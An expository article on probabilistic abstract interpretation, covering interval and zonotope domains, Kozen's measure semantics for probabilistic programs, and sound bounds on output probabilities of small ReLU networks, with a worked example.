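# Probabilistic abstract interpretation, from probabilistic programs to neural networks

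## Abstract interpretation, probability measures and networks as programs

Probabilistic abstract interpretation is a group of methods for working out how likely a program's possible results are without running the program on every input. It combines probability theory, which attaches weights to outcomes, with abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s and which computes a description that covers everything a program can do. A classical analysis may prove that a robot's controller never exceeds its speed limit, while a probabilistic one may prove that it exceeds the limit in at most one run in a thousand. Researchers first applied these methods to ordinary programs with random choices or uncertain inputs, and later to neural networks, which have the form of very simple programs.

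Some of these methods return guaranteed bounds on a probability, while others return an approximation without a guarantee. The difference depends on what counts as a sound abstraction of a distribution. There are several definitions, all of which build on an older notion of soundness that doesn't involve probabilities.

### Covering a set of values with intervals

In the summer of 1973, Radhia Cousot heard Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that hold whenever execution reaches a certain point. Patrick Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that she wanted to calculate the invariants instead and proposed starting with intervals.

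Suppose a program has two variables, a and b, and at some point the pair (a, b) can be either (0, 1) or (3, −9). These two states form the concrete set. The interval domain replaces them with one interval per variable, a in [0, 3] and b in [−9, 1]. This pair of intervals is an abstract object that takes four numbers to write down, however many states the concrete set has. Its concretization, written γ, is the set of states it stands for. Here that is a full rectangle, which includes (1, 0), a state the program never reaches. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) use these numbers in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* to show where the imprecision comes from.

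An abstract object is sound for a concrete set when its concretization contains the whole set. If b ≤ 2 holds everywhere in the rectangle, this proves that it holds in every state the program can reach, even if the rectangle also contains unreachable states. If some point in the rectangle violates a condition, however, that point may be unreachable, so the analysis has to return "unknown".

For intervals, every set S has a most precise sound description in the domain, the smallest box α(S) that contains it. For a single variable, this is [min S, max S]. The functions α and γ form a Galois connection, which means that for every concrete set S and every abstract object A, α(S) lies within A exactly when S lies within γ(A). We can therefore check whether S lies within γ(A) by comparing two boxes, even when both sets are infinite. The Cousots had the two functions before they found the name "Galois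 connection" in Garrett Birkhoff's book on lattice theory, which a colleague had pointed them to.

Soundness does not depend on a Galois connection, although having one is convenient. Cousot and Monerau remark in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* that a concretization function alone may be enough. This matters for neural networks because the domains analysts use for them typically have no smallest sound object.

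An analysis also has to follow the program from one statement to the next. A statement f turns a set of states S into the set f(S) of all resulting states. An abstract transformer f♯ imitates this step on abstract objects, and it is sound if

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f♯(A)) for every abstract object A.

The simplest case is interval addition, [l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]. It is sound because if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. Multiplication by a negative constant swaps the ends of an interval, and an increasing function acts on each end separately. Sound transformers compose, so if each statement has one, running them in order gives a sound result for the entire program. But even if each step is the best possible in its domain, the final object may be larger, and so less precise, than the best one for the whole chain.

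### Zonotopes and the x − x problem

If x lies in [−1, 1], a program that computes x − x always returns 0. Interval subtraction returns [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], because the two intervals do not record that they describe the same quantity. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, shows the same problem in a tiny network, in which one neuron computes −x and the next adds it to x. For inputs in [0, 1], the interval analysis returns [−1, 1].

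Zonotopes repair this by writing every variable as a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols ε₁, …, εₘ, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

xᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ₁ε₁ + … + aᵢₘεₘ.

With x = ε₁, the difference x − x is ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. The zonotope is the set of joint values the variables take as the symbols range over their cube, so it is the image of a cube under an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). For instance, the pair (2 + ε₁, 2 + ε₁) gives the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), whereas the smallest box around that segment is a full square. The interval for a single variable is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

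*A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) developed this representation into an abstract domain for numerical programs, in which the shared symbols preserve affine correlations between variables. Affine operations lose no precision because they only recombine coefficients. For other operations, the analysis substitutes a linear approximation and adds a new noise symbol to account for the error, as *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) describes.

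The drawback is that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope the way min and max turn one into a box, as noted in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which documents a verification tool. In the plane, every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope. If one is centred on a disc and contains it, for example, trimming two opposite corners gives a smaller zonotope that still contains the disc. The trimming can continue forever, so the disc has no smallest zonotope around it, and zonotopes have no Galois connection of the kind intervals have.

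### Measures and push-forwards

A measure gives each measurable set of states a non-negative weight, and the weight of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. A probability measure, also called a distribution, is a measure whose total weight is 1. For example, the probability measure for a fair die gives each face the weight 1/6, so it gives the set of even faces the weight 1/2.

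A sub-probability measure has a total weight of at most 1. It can describe the results of a program that may not stop. For example, if a program rolls a fair die, loops forever on a six, and otherwise prints the number, its printed results have a total weight of 5/6. The remaining 1/6 is the probability that it never prints anything.

The word "measurable" is needed because some sets of real numbers cannot be given a weight. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, recall Vitali's 1905 construction of sets that cannot consistently be assigned a length. Intervals, boxes and polygons are measurable, and so is any set built from them by complements and countable unions.

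When a program applies a function f to a random input x with distribution μ, the distribution of f(x) is the push-forward of μ, written f∗μ. To find the weight of a set W of outputs, one collects all the inputs that f sends into W and takes their weight under μ:

f∗μ(W) = μ(f⁻¹(W)).

If we apply f(n) = max(0, n − 3) to the same die, the faces 1, 2 and 3 all go to 0, so the output 0 has weight 1/2. The outputs 1, 2 and 3 have weight 1/6 each, and the total is still 1. Most modern neural networks use an unshifted version of this function, max(0, x), which also concentrates probability at zero. In Kozen's semantics of probabilistic programs, every statement, including random choices and loops, similarly transforms one measure into another.

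Two inputs require a measure on pairs. If the inputs are independent, this is the product measure, which gives a rectangle B₁ × B₂ the weight μ₁(B₁) · μ₂(B₂). If each input is also uniform on [−1, 1], the weight of any measurable part of the square [−1, 1]² is its area divided by 4.

### Networks as programs without loops

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map Wx + b, whose weights W and biases b are learned in training, and then applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The entries of these vectors are called neurons, and those between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. The network can be written as a program without loops that computes each neuron in order, with one assignment per neuron. Albarghouthi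 points out that recurrent networks, which process sequences, can also be written without loops, because the length of the input fixes the number of repetitions and the loop body can be copied that many times.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) used this view in *AI2* to apply classical abstract interpretation to neural networks. They treat a network as a composition of affine maps with conditions attached. ReLU on one coordinate leaves the vector unchanged if that coordinate is at least zero and otherwise sets the coordinate to zero. A convolutional layer becomes an affine map with many repeated weights, and a max-pooling layer becomes a list of cases. The input space therefore divides into regions, and the network is affine on each.

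Their leading example is an image of a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may brighten any of 84 pixels. That allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images, too many to test one by one. A single zonotope represents all of them exactly, and one pass through the abstract layers proved that a convolutional network classifies every one as an 8. By 2025 such analyses had handled networks with up to a million neurons.

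### The running example

The running example is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

```
s1 := x1 + x2
s2 := x1 − x2
h1 := max(0, s1)
h2 := max(0, s2)
y  := h1 + h2
```

This network is the first part of a larger one that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) use to illustrate their verifier DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They let both inputs range over [−1, 1] without assigning probabilities. Here x1 and x2 are also independent and uniform on that interval, and the task is to find the probability that y exceeds 1.

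This network is small enough to solve by hand. The signs of s1 and s2 change along the two diagonals of the input square, which cut it into four triangles of area 1. On each triangle y is an affine function of the inputs.

| Triangle | s1 | s2 | y | Area where y > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | positive | positive | 2·x1 | 3/4 |
| Top | positive | negative | x1 + x2 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 1/4 |
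| Left | negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

In the right triangle, y exceeds 1 where x1 exceeds 1/2. That excludes only the tip near the centre of the square, a triangle of area 1/4, and leaves 3/4. In the top triangle the condition is x1 + x2 > 1, which holds in a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its base is 1 and its height 1/2, so its area is 1/4. The bottom triangle is the mirror image of the top one, and the left triangle contributes nothing. The areas add up to 5/4, and since the whole square has area 4, the probability is

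P(y > 1) = (5/4) / 4 = 5/16 = 0.3125.

The same picture shows that the true range of y is [0, 2] and that y is exactly 0 with probability 1/4, the share of the left triangle. The output distribution therefore combines a point mass at zero with a continuous part, so a density function alone cannot describe it.

Interval analysis of the same program puts both s1 and s2 in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 2], and addition gives y in [0, 4]. This result is sound but twice as wide as the true range. The analysis loses precision in the last line because the separate intervals for h1 and h2 don't record that the two can't both equal 2. The value of h1 is 2 only when both inputs equal 1, while h2 is 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

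Zonotopes retain part of it. Start with x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂, so that s1 = ε₁ + ε₂ and s2 = ε₁ − ε₂, both exact. ReLU is not affine on [−2, 2], so Albarghouthi's transformer encloses its graph in a parallelogram. For an input s between l < 0 and u > 0 the slope is λ = u/(u − l), and the output is λs + η + η·ε with a new symbol ε and η = u(1 − λ)/2. Here λ and η both equal 1/2, and the results are

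h1 = ½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃,
h2 = ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄.

The ε₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound gets worse because the parallelogram extends below zero where ReLU does not. DeepPoly, which keeps an interval, one linear upper constraint and one linear lower constraint for each neuron, obtains [0, 3].

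None of these ranges shows how likely y is to exceed 1, and a sharper set would not help. Even the exact range [0, 2] contains values on both sides of 1, so it only bounds that probability between 0 and 1. y is always 0 if the input distribution is concentrated on the point (−1, 0), and always 2 if it is concentrated on (1, 0). Both distributions respect the limits [−1, 1], so an analysis that starts from those limits alone has to allow for both. Cousot and Monerau describe replacing random choices with merely possible ones in this way as sound but very wasteful of information.

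Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, report significant progress in checking whether a network meets a specification for all admissible inputs, but call probabilistic verification "comparatively underdeveloped". Many existing tools run the network on random samples. For the small network above, this would soon produce an estimate near 0.31, but never a guaranteed bound. A guarantee requires abstract objects that carry weights as well as shapes, and a concretization that yields a set of measures instead of the classical set of states.

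## Programs as transformers of distributions: Kozen's semantics

To judge whether an abstract object covers the distribution of a program's results, one needs an exact definition of that distribution. A semantics provides this by assigning a mathematical object to every program. Kozen's *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (1981; conference version 1979) gives two semantics for a small language with assignments, random values, tests and while loops, and shows that they agree. The approach is still in use. *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025), for example, combines Kozen's random sampling with differential equations, so that one program can describe both a digital controller and the physical process around it.

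### Random streams and operators

In Kozen's stream semantics, all the random values a run could need are in an infinite stream that exists before the run starts. Each call to random() takes the next value from the stream. Once the stream is fixed, the run is deterministic, so the program is an ordinary function that takes the initial values of the variables and a stream, and returns the final values and the unread rest of the stream. This function is partial because it has no result when the program runs forever. It is also measurable, so the set of inputs that lead to a given measurable set of results always has a weight.

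Suppose the stream begins with 0.2 and 0.5, and the program computes random() ÷ random(). Dahlqvist and colleagues point out that evaluating the left call first gives 0.4, while evaluating the right call first gives 2.5. The result still has the same distribution in either order, because swapping the first two values of the stream doesn't change the stream's distribution.

In the operator semantics, the state is a measure on the possible values of the variables, and a program e is a map ⟦e⟧ from measures to measures. There are no streams or individual runs. Kozen also allows signed measures, which can have negative weights, because one can add, subtract and scale them freely, as in any vector space. The norm, or size, of a non-negative measure is its total weight. With this norm the measures form a Banach space, a vector space in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to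 one another has a limit. Every program is a continuous linear operator on this space that maps non-negative measures to non-negative measures and never increases their total weight.

The link between the two semantics is a push-forward. Let ρ be the distribution of the stream, and draw the initial values from μ independently of it. Then

⟦e⟧(μ)(B) = (μ ⊗ ρ)({(s, ω) : started with values s and stream ω, e halts with values in B}),

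where ⊗ is the product measure. For a single assignment this follows directly from the definitions. For a sequence e₁; e₂, the second statement has to find a stream that is as good as new. It does, because the random values are independent and all have the same distribution. The unread part of the stream therefore also has distribution ρ, and it is independent of everything the program has computed so far. An induction over the structure of the program takes care of the rest.

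The operator acts on every measure, including those spread over a continuum of states, yet Kozen proved that a program's behaviour on fixed inputs determines all of it. A fixed input s corresponds to the Dirac measure δₛ, which puts weight 1 on the single state s. The output for any other measure is a weighted average of the outputs for fixed inputs:

⟦e⟧(μ)(B) = ∫ ⟦e⟧(δₛ)(B) μ(ds).

If there are only n states, the theorem is ordinary linear algebra. A measure is a row of n numbers, and the operator is an n × n matrix whose k-th row is the output for the k-th state.

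On the real line, some continuous linear operators on measures are not computed by any program. Every measure splits uniquely into point masses and a remainder that has none. One such operator discards the point masses and moves the total mass of the remainder to the number 0. It sends every δₛ to the zero measure, but the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to δ₀. No program can do this, because a program acts on one state at a time, and its result does not depend on which distribution the state came from.

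### An operator for each construct

An assignment x := f(…) pushes a measure μ forward along the function that replaces the value of x with f(…) and keeps the other variables unchanged. For a program with one variable, x := 0 sends μ to μ(ℝ)·δ₀. The factor μ(ℝ), the total weight of μ, makes the operator linear. It also ensures that an assignment after a loop doesn't restore the probability lost to runs of the loop that never terminate.

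Monniaux's *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics* models x := random() in two steps. The first creates an auxiliary variable with the generator's distribution μ_R, which turns μ into the product μ ⊗ μ_R because the new value is independent of all earlier ones. The second copies this variable into x and then discards the variable, which is a push-forward. A sequence e₁; e₂ becomes the composition ⟦e₂⟧ ∘ ⟦e₁⟧.

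A test b divides the measure between the two branches. Write T_b for the operator that keeps the weight on the states satisfying b and removes the rest, so that T_b(μ)(B) = μ(B ∩ b). Then

⟦if b then e₁ else e₂⟧(μ) = ⟦e₁⟧(T_b μ) + ⟦e₂⟧(T_¬b μ).

For a fair die and the test n ≤ 2, the first branch receives a measure of total weight 1/3 and the second a measure of total weight 2/3. The semantics does not rescale these measures into conditional distributions of weight 1, so the results of the two branches can simply be added.

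A while loop means the same as a test followed, if it succeeds, by the body and the whole loop again. Unfolding this equation repeatedly gives an infinite sum:

⟦while b do e⟧(μ) = T_¬b(μ) + T_¬b ⟦e⟧ T_b(μ) + T_¬b (⟦e⟧ T_b)²(μ) + …

The term with exponent k contains the weight that leaves the loop after exactly k passes. The partial sums only grow, and their total weight never exceeds that of μ, so they have a limit. An analyser cannot add infinitely many terms, so abstract interpretation has to bound this limit in another way.

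### A loop with numbers

Dahlqvist and colleagues work through the following program, in which coin() returns 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each:

```
x := 0
while x = 0 do
    x := coin()
```

In the stream semantics, the program halts after exactly k flips if the stream starts with k − 1 zeros followed by a one. The set of such streams has probability 2⁻ᵏ. These probabilities add up to 1, and the average number of flips is 2. The program runs forever only on the stream of all zeros, which has probability 0.

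In the operator semantics, the first line turns any probability measure into δ₀. No weight can leave the loop yet, so the first term of the sum is zero. One pass through the body gives ½δ₀ + ½δ₁, and the ½δ₁ leaves. The remaining ½δ₀ goes through the body again and becomes ¼δ₀ + ¼δ₁, so the next term is ¼δ₁. After ten passes, 1023/1024 of the weight has left, and the sum over all passes is δ₁. The weight that leaves after each pass equals the probability of the streams on which the program ends at that point.

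The same operator also handles other inputs. If x starts as 0 with probability 0.5, as 1 with probability 0.3 and as 7 with probability 0.2, the loop alone returns 0.8·δ₁ + 0.2·δ₇.

Other loops are harder to analyze. For example, a program can walk on a grid, taking one step at a time in a random direction, until it returns to its starting point. On a two-dimensional grid, its output has total weight 1, although the expected number of steps is infinite. On a three-dimensional grid, the total weight is below 1 because the walk has a positive probability of never returning. The formula for the loop is the same in both cases, and showing that the total weights differ requires a theorem from probability theory.

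Even a loop with a known number of passes can require further analysis. Another of their programs estimates π by drawing a billion random points in a square and counting those inside a quarter circle. The exact output distribution is a rescaled binomial distribution, but one still has to bound its tails to learn how accurate the estimate is. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.002 with probability above 99.9%, and Hoeffding's inequality lowers this bound to about 0.0003 at the same probability. Kozen's semantics defines the right answer but does not provide a way to calculate it.

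### Why a non-linear network is linear on measures

A ReLU network is not linear in its inputs. For example, ReLU(−1) + ReLU(1) is 1, while ReLU(−1 + 1) is 0. Linearity on measures concerns a different kind of sum. Adding two measures mixes two populations of inputs without adding any input to another. If half the inputs are −1 and half are 1, then ReLU sends the measure ½δ₋₁ + ½δ₁ to ½δ₀ + ½δ₁, the same mixture of the separate results. In general, for any measurable function f,

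f∗(aμ + bν)(W) = aμ(f⁻¹(W)) + bν(f⁻¹(W)) = a·f∗μ(W) + b·f∗ν(W).

The price is that the space of measures has infinitely many dimensions, even for a network with a single input.

Push-forwards compose in the same order as functions. If a network f alternates affine maps A₁, …, A_L with the activation R, which applies ReLU to every coordinate, then

f∗ = (A_L)∗ ∘ R∗ ∘ … ∘ R∗ ∘ (A₁)∗.

A feedforward network has no loops, so no probability mass is lost, and all the randomness comes from the inputs. An analysis can therefore treat the layers one at a time, as long as it passes a joint measure over the whole layer to the next one. Separate distributions for the individual neurons would lose the dependence between them.

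For a single neuron, ReLU is a test with two branches:

ReLU∗μ = T_{s ≥ 0}(μ) + μ({s < 0})·δ₀.

A ReLU moves all the mass below zero to a single point, creating an atom, which is a point with positive mass. Each neuron tests whether its input is below zero, so a layer of k neurons can split the measure into as many as 2ᵏ pieces, and exact calculation soon takes too much computation.

The running example has four pieces. Its affine layer rotates and stretches the input square into a larger one with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The area doubles to 8, so the density falls from 1/4 to 1/8. ReLU then acts on each quadrant of the (s1, s2) plane:

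| Quadrant | Where its weight of 1/4 goes |
|---|---|
| s1 > 0, s2 > 0 | stays in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), density 1/8 |
| s1 > 0, s2 < 0 | onto the segment h2 = 0, with density (2 − h1)/8 along it |
| s1 < 0, s2 > 0 | onto the segment h1 = 0, with density (2 − h2)/8 along it |
| s1 < 0, s2 < 0 | onto the point (0, 0) |

The last line sets y := h1 + h2. For 0 < t ≤ 2, the triangle contributes density t/8 at y = t, and each segment contributes (2 − t)/8. The output measure therefore has an atom of mass 1/4 at y = 0 and density 1/2 − t/8 on (0, 2]. Integrating the density from 1 to 2 gives 5/16, the same value we got from the areas in the input square.

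The atom rules out a density for y, as the hand calculation showed. One step earlier, h1 and h2 already have no joint density, because the two segments and the corner point carry three quarters of the weight but have area 0, and a density gives weight 0 to every set of area 0. The usual change-of-variables formula for densities requires an invertible map, so it fails at this layer, but the push-forward still works.

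### Reading the program backward

So far a measure has travelled forward from the inputs to the outputs. One can also start from a question about the output and carry it back to the inputs. For a bounded measurable function g on the outputs,

∫ g d(f∗μ) = ∫ (g ∘ f) dμ.

The left side is the expected value of g under the output distribution, and the right side is the expected value of g(f(x)) under the input distribution. If g is 1 on a set W and 0 elsewhere, the equation is the definition of the push-forward. Panangaden (2015), in *Probabilistic Languages and Semantics*, gives the standard method for extending such equations to other functions. The equation extends by linearity to functions with finitely many values, then by increasing limits to non-negative functions, and finally to any bounded function, which is the difference of two non-negative ones.

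In the running example, let g(y) be 1 if y > 1 and 0 otherwise. Substituting the assignments from last to first turns g into a function of the inputs that is 1 exactly when max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) > 1, the region of area 5/4 found by hand. We can now change the input distribution without going through the network again. If the inputs are uniform on the right half of the square, where x1 ≥ 0, the probability doubles to (5/4)/2 = 5/8, because the whole region lies in that half. A forward calculation would have to be repeated for the new distribution, but its result can be used for any question about the output, whereas the backward calculation has to be repeated for each new g. Taking g(y) = y, for example, gives the mean output, 2/3 for the original inputs.

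Kozen developed the backward reading in a probabilistic version of dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what holds after a program has run. In classical logic a predicate is true or false in a state. Panangaden summarises Kozen's generalisation: a measurable function replaces the predicate, a distribution replaces the state, and the integral of the function replaces the statement that the state satisfies the predicate. Dahlqvist and Kozen (2019), in *Semantics of higher-order probabilistic programs with conditioning*, describe the resulting semantics as equivalent and dual to the one on measures. Each construct then has two readings:

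| Statement | Forward, from μ before to a measure after | Backward, from g after to a function before |
|---|---|---|
| x := f(…) | push-forward | g with f(…) substituted for x |
| x := random() | product with μ_R, then push-forward | average of g over the values of x |
| e₁; e₂ | e₁, then e₂ | e₂, then e₁ |
| if b then e₁ else e₂ | restrict to each branch and add | result of e₁ where b holds, result of e₂ elsewhere |
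| while b do e | infinite sum | smallest non-negative solution of the unfolded equation |

The last entry specifies the smallest solution because the equation may have several. For a loop that does nothing forever, the unfolded equation is h = h, which every function solves. The smallest non-negative solution is 0, which matches the forward reading, in which no weight ever leaves the loop.

McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, call the function on the right the weakest pre-expectation of g. According to *Probabilistic Computations*, Kozen replaced the nondeterministic choice in Dijkstra's language with random choice, and McIver and Morgan restored nondeterministic choice while keeping random choice. A nondeterministic choice has no probabilities, so a guarantee must hold whichever option is taken, and the pre-expectation is the smaller of the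 two possible values.

Nondeterministic choice breaks linearity. Suppose a program sets x to either 0 or 1, and nothing is known about how the choice is made. The guaranteed probabilities of x = 0 and x = 1 are both 0, but the guaranteed probability that x is one or the other is 1. A single output measure cannot express this, so Monniaux takes the result of such a program to be a set of measures. This also covers inputs whose distribution is only partly known.

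### Other spaces for the same programs

Kozen's 1981 language has no functions that take other functions as arguments, and no statement for conditioning on an observation. Dahlqvist and Kozen add both while keeping programs as linear operators. A function of two random arguments is linear in each but not in the pair, so they combine the two spaces with a tensor product, which turns the function into a linear one. As a result, their type system forbids using a random sample twice, and each use needs a fresh one. They model Bayesian inference, which works back from an observation to its likely causes, as the adjoint of the program's operator, which is another backward reading.

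*Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (Di Pierro and Wiklicky, 2013), which shares its main title with Kozen's paper, extends the state space with program points. Di Pierro and Wiklicky object that Kozen's operator relates only inputs to final outputs, whereas a program analysis often needs to know what happens in between. The operator also treats all endless runs alike, so an operating system that runs correctly forever and a program that increases a counter until it overflows both contribute nothing to the output distribution. They therefore attach a label to every program point and build a matrix that describes one step of execution on pairs of a state and a label. Applying the matrix n times gives the distribution over these pairs after n steps. As n grows, the part at the final label approaches Kozen's output, but one cannot recover the intermediate steps from Kozen's operator.

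They also say that Kozen's semantics leaves correlations between variables implicit. A joint measure already contains every correlation, so this point is about representation. Their matrices make the structure explicit by using a tensor product to combine one factor per variable, so an analysis can simplify each variable separately.

Their matrices act on a Hilbert space, a complete vector space with an inner product. For a countable set of states, this space consists of the sequences whose squares have a finite sum. A distribution and the function to be averaged over it are both vectors in this space, and their inner product is the expected value. In Kozen's semantics, measures and the functions integrated against them belong to different spaces.

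The drawback is that even x := 1 is no longer a continuous operator. The uniform distribution on n values has length 1/√n in the Hilbert space, and the assignment sends it to a vector of length 1, stretching it by a factor of √n, which grows without bound. In Kozen's norm both measures have size 1, so the problem does not arise. Di Pierro and Wiklicky address this with weak limits. They truncate the infinite matrix to finite ones and require only that the inner product with each question converges as the matrices grow.

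They accept this complication because the inner product also defines which approximation is closest. They use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one, to compress the program's operator onto a smaller space. The analysis is meant to approximate the true distribution as closely as possible, and its results may be above or below the true probability.

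## What makes an abstraction of a distribution sound

A sound analysis has a different aim from the least-squares approximation that Di Pierro and Wiklicky look for. It returns a set of measures that is certain to contain the true one. The abstract object a is still a finite description, such as a short list of numbers, but its concretization γ(a) is now a set of measures instead of a set of states. An abstract transformer f♯ for a layer f is sound if

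f∗μ ∈ γ(f♯(a)) for every abstract object a and every measure μ in γ(a).

Monniaux applies the classical soundness condition to measures, changing only the concrete objects. Cousot and Monerau point out that evaluating the concretization function γ is the only way to know what an abstract result means. For instance, the interval [0, 4] can stand for a set of numbers or for all probability measures that give the interval weight 1.

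Under the second reading, ordinary interval analysis is a sound probabilistic analysis. If μ(B) = 1 for a box B and f maps B into B′, then f⁻¹(B′) contains B, so f∗μ(B′) = 1. The interval result for the running example therefore holds for every distribution on the input square, but it still gives no useful bound on the probability of y > 1.

### From one layer to the whole network

Sound transformers compose for measures as they do for sets of states. Let f♯ and g♯ be sound, and let μ be any measure in γ(a).

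1. Since f♯ is sound, f∗μ lies in γ(f♯(a)).
2. Since g♯ is sound, g∗(f∗μ), which equals (g ∘ f)∗μ, lies in γ(g♯(f♯(a))).

One sound transformer for affine maps and one for each type of activation function are therefore enough for a feed-forward network of any depth, as long as the first abstract object covers the true input distribution.

Abstract objects tend to grow from layer to layer, so an analyser also has to simplify them. Replacing a with a simpler object b is sound if γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). Soundness rules out wrong answers, but larger sets are less informative. For example, an analyser could soundly return the set of all probability measures after every layer, but this would be useless because the set excludes no distribution.

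### Why one fitted distribution is not enough

Suppose γ(a) contains a single measure ν. The condition then requires the next object to represent f∗ν exactly, so even a close approximation fails. If ν consists of finitely many point masses, one can meet the condition by running the layer on each point and keeping the weights. A normal distribution meets it under an affine map, because the result is also normal. But applying ReLU next creates an atom at zero, which no normal distribution with positive variance has.

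Moment matching allows this error. After each layer, it replaces the layer's output distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for these moments for several activation functions, including ReLU. On random networks with large input variance, the method's error was typically tens to thousands of times smaller than that of common alternatives. For normally distributed inputs, its mean and covariance are exact after one hidden layer, but the next layer receives the fitted distribution instead of the true one.

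Kuang and Lin construct a network for which this method's error can be made arbitrarily large. The first layer outputs 0 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, and the method fits a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The second layer outputs a constant α if its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The true output is always 0, but the fitted distribution has about 2.3% of its mass above 3, so the method returns a mean output of about 0.023α, an error that grows in proportion to α.

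They also prove that the error shrinks quickly for concentrated inputs. If the standard deviation of the input falls in proportion to 1/λ, the error falls at least as fast as 1/λ⁴, measured in a distance based on smooth test functions. Linearizing the network generally achieves only 1/λ². The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It gives a rate of convergence rather than a certified error for a particular network.

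In the running example, y has mean 2/3 and variance 7/18. A normal distribution with these moments gives P(y > 1) ≈ 0.297, which is close to the true 0.3125. It also gives negative outputs a probability of 14%, although y is never negative. We cannot tell from the fit alone whether 0.297 is too high or too low, or by how much.

### Upper and lower probabilities

The same mean and variance can also describe a set. Let γ(a) contain every probability measure on [0, 2] with mean 2/3 and variance 7/18. The true distribution of y belongs to this set, so the object is sound. To answer a question about an event A, one takes the extremes over the set:

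P̲(A) = inf { μ(A) : μ ∈ γ(a) } and P̄(A) = sup { μ(A) : μ ∈ γ(a) }.

These are the lower and upper probabilities of A, and the true probability lies between them. For a numerical quantity g, the infimum and supremum of ∫ g dμ similarly give lower and upper expectations.

For the set just defined, two quadratic functions give the bounds on P(y > 1). The mean of y² is 7/18 + (2/3)² = 5/6. The function y² − y is at most 0 on [0, 1] and at most 2 on [1, 2], so its mean, 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6, is at most 2·P(y > 1). Therefore P(y > 1) is at least 1/12. The function (3y − y²)/2 is at least 0 on [0, 2] and at least 1 on [1, 2], so P(y > 1) is at most its mean, 7/12.

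Neither bound can be tightened. The measure with weights 5/12, 1/2 and 1/12 on the points 0, 1 and 2 has the required moments and reaches the lower bound. Moving the middle point slightly above 1 and adjusting the weights to keep the same moments brings P(y > 1) arbitrarily close to 7/12. The range [1/12, 7/12] is much less specific than 0.297, but it contains P(y > 1) for every distribution in the set.

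A set of distributions can give loose bounds on one quantity and exact bounds on another. Here the lower and upper expectations of y are both 2/3. Combining bounds on separate events can lose precision. The lower probability of y > 1 is 1/12 and that of y ≤ 1 is 5/12, which add up to only 1/2, although one of the two events must occur. It is therefore better to compute each bound from the whole set than to combine earlier bounds.

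Suppose a specification allows a failure probability of at most 1/1000. An upper probability of 1/1000 or less proves that the network meets the specification, while a lower probability above 1/1000 proves that it doesn't. Otherwise the result is "unknown". Enlarging γ(a) can turn a proof into "unknown", but it can't produce a false proof.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, applies this approach to a set of distributions with a fixed mean and covariance. Kishida bounds the largest conditional value-at-risk over the set, where conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Unlike a failure probability, CVaR also reflects how severe the failures are. The resulting conditions can be checked by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices.

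### What conserved mass adds

Some abstract objects bound masses only from above. Monniaux illustrates this with three disjoint regions A, B and C, where μ(A) ≤ 0.5, μ(B) ≤ 0.4, μ(C) ≤ 0.4 and μ has no weight elsewhere. The zero measure satisfies all these constraints, and if γ(a) includes it, the lower probability of every event is 0.

This possibility matters for programs with loops, because some of them never halt. Upper bounds are still useful for such programs. In one of Monniaux's motivating examples, an engineer wants an upper bound on the probability that a copying machine with redundant sensors will fail.

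A feed-forward network has no loops and conserves mass, so its output measure always has total weight 1. Adding this constraint to the three upper bounds excludes the zero measure. Regions B and C can hold at most 0.8 together, so A must hold at least 0.2. In the same way, B and C must hold at least 0.1 each. For disjoint regions that cover all the mass, with upper bounds uᵢ, the rule is

μ(Aᵢ) ≥ max(0, 1 − Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ).

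The upper bounds add up to 1.3, so each of the three resulting ranges is 0.3 wide, the amount by which the total exceeds 1. If the upper bounds added up to exactly 1, they would determine all the masses. If they added up to less than 1, no probability measure could satisfy them, so a sound analysis never produces such bounds.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use this rule in their analysis of networks, together with the reverse rule, which lowers a region's upper bound when the other regions must hold more mass. They tighten the bounds after each affine step because the step can leave them looser than necessary. The rule also works for a program that provably halts with at least a given probability. If that probability is 0.95, for example, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.95 and region A holds at least 0.15.

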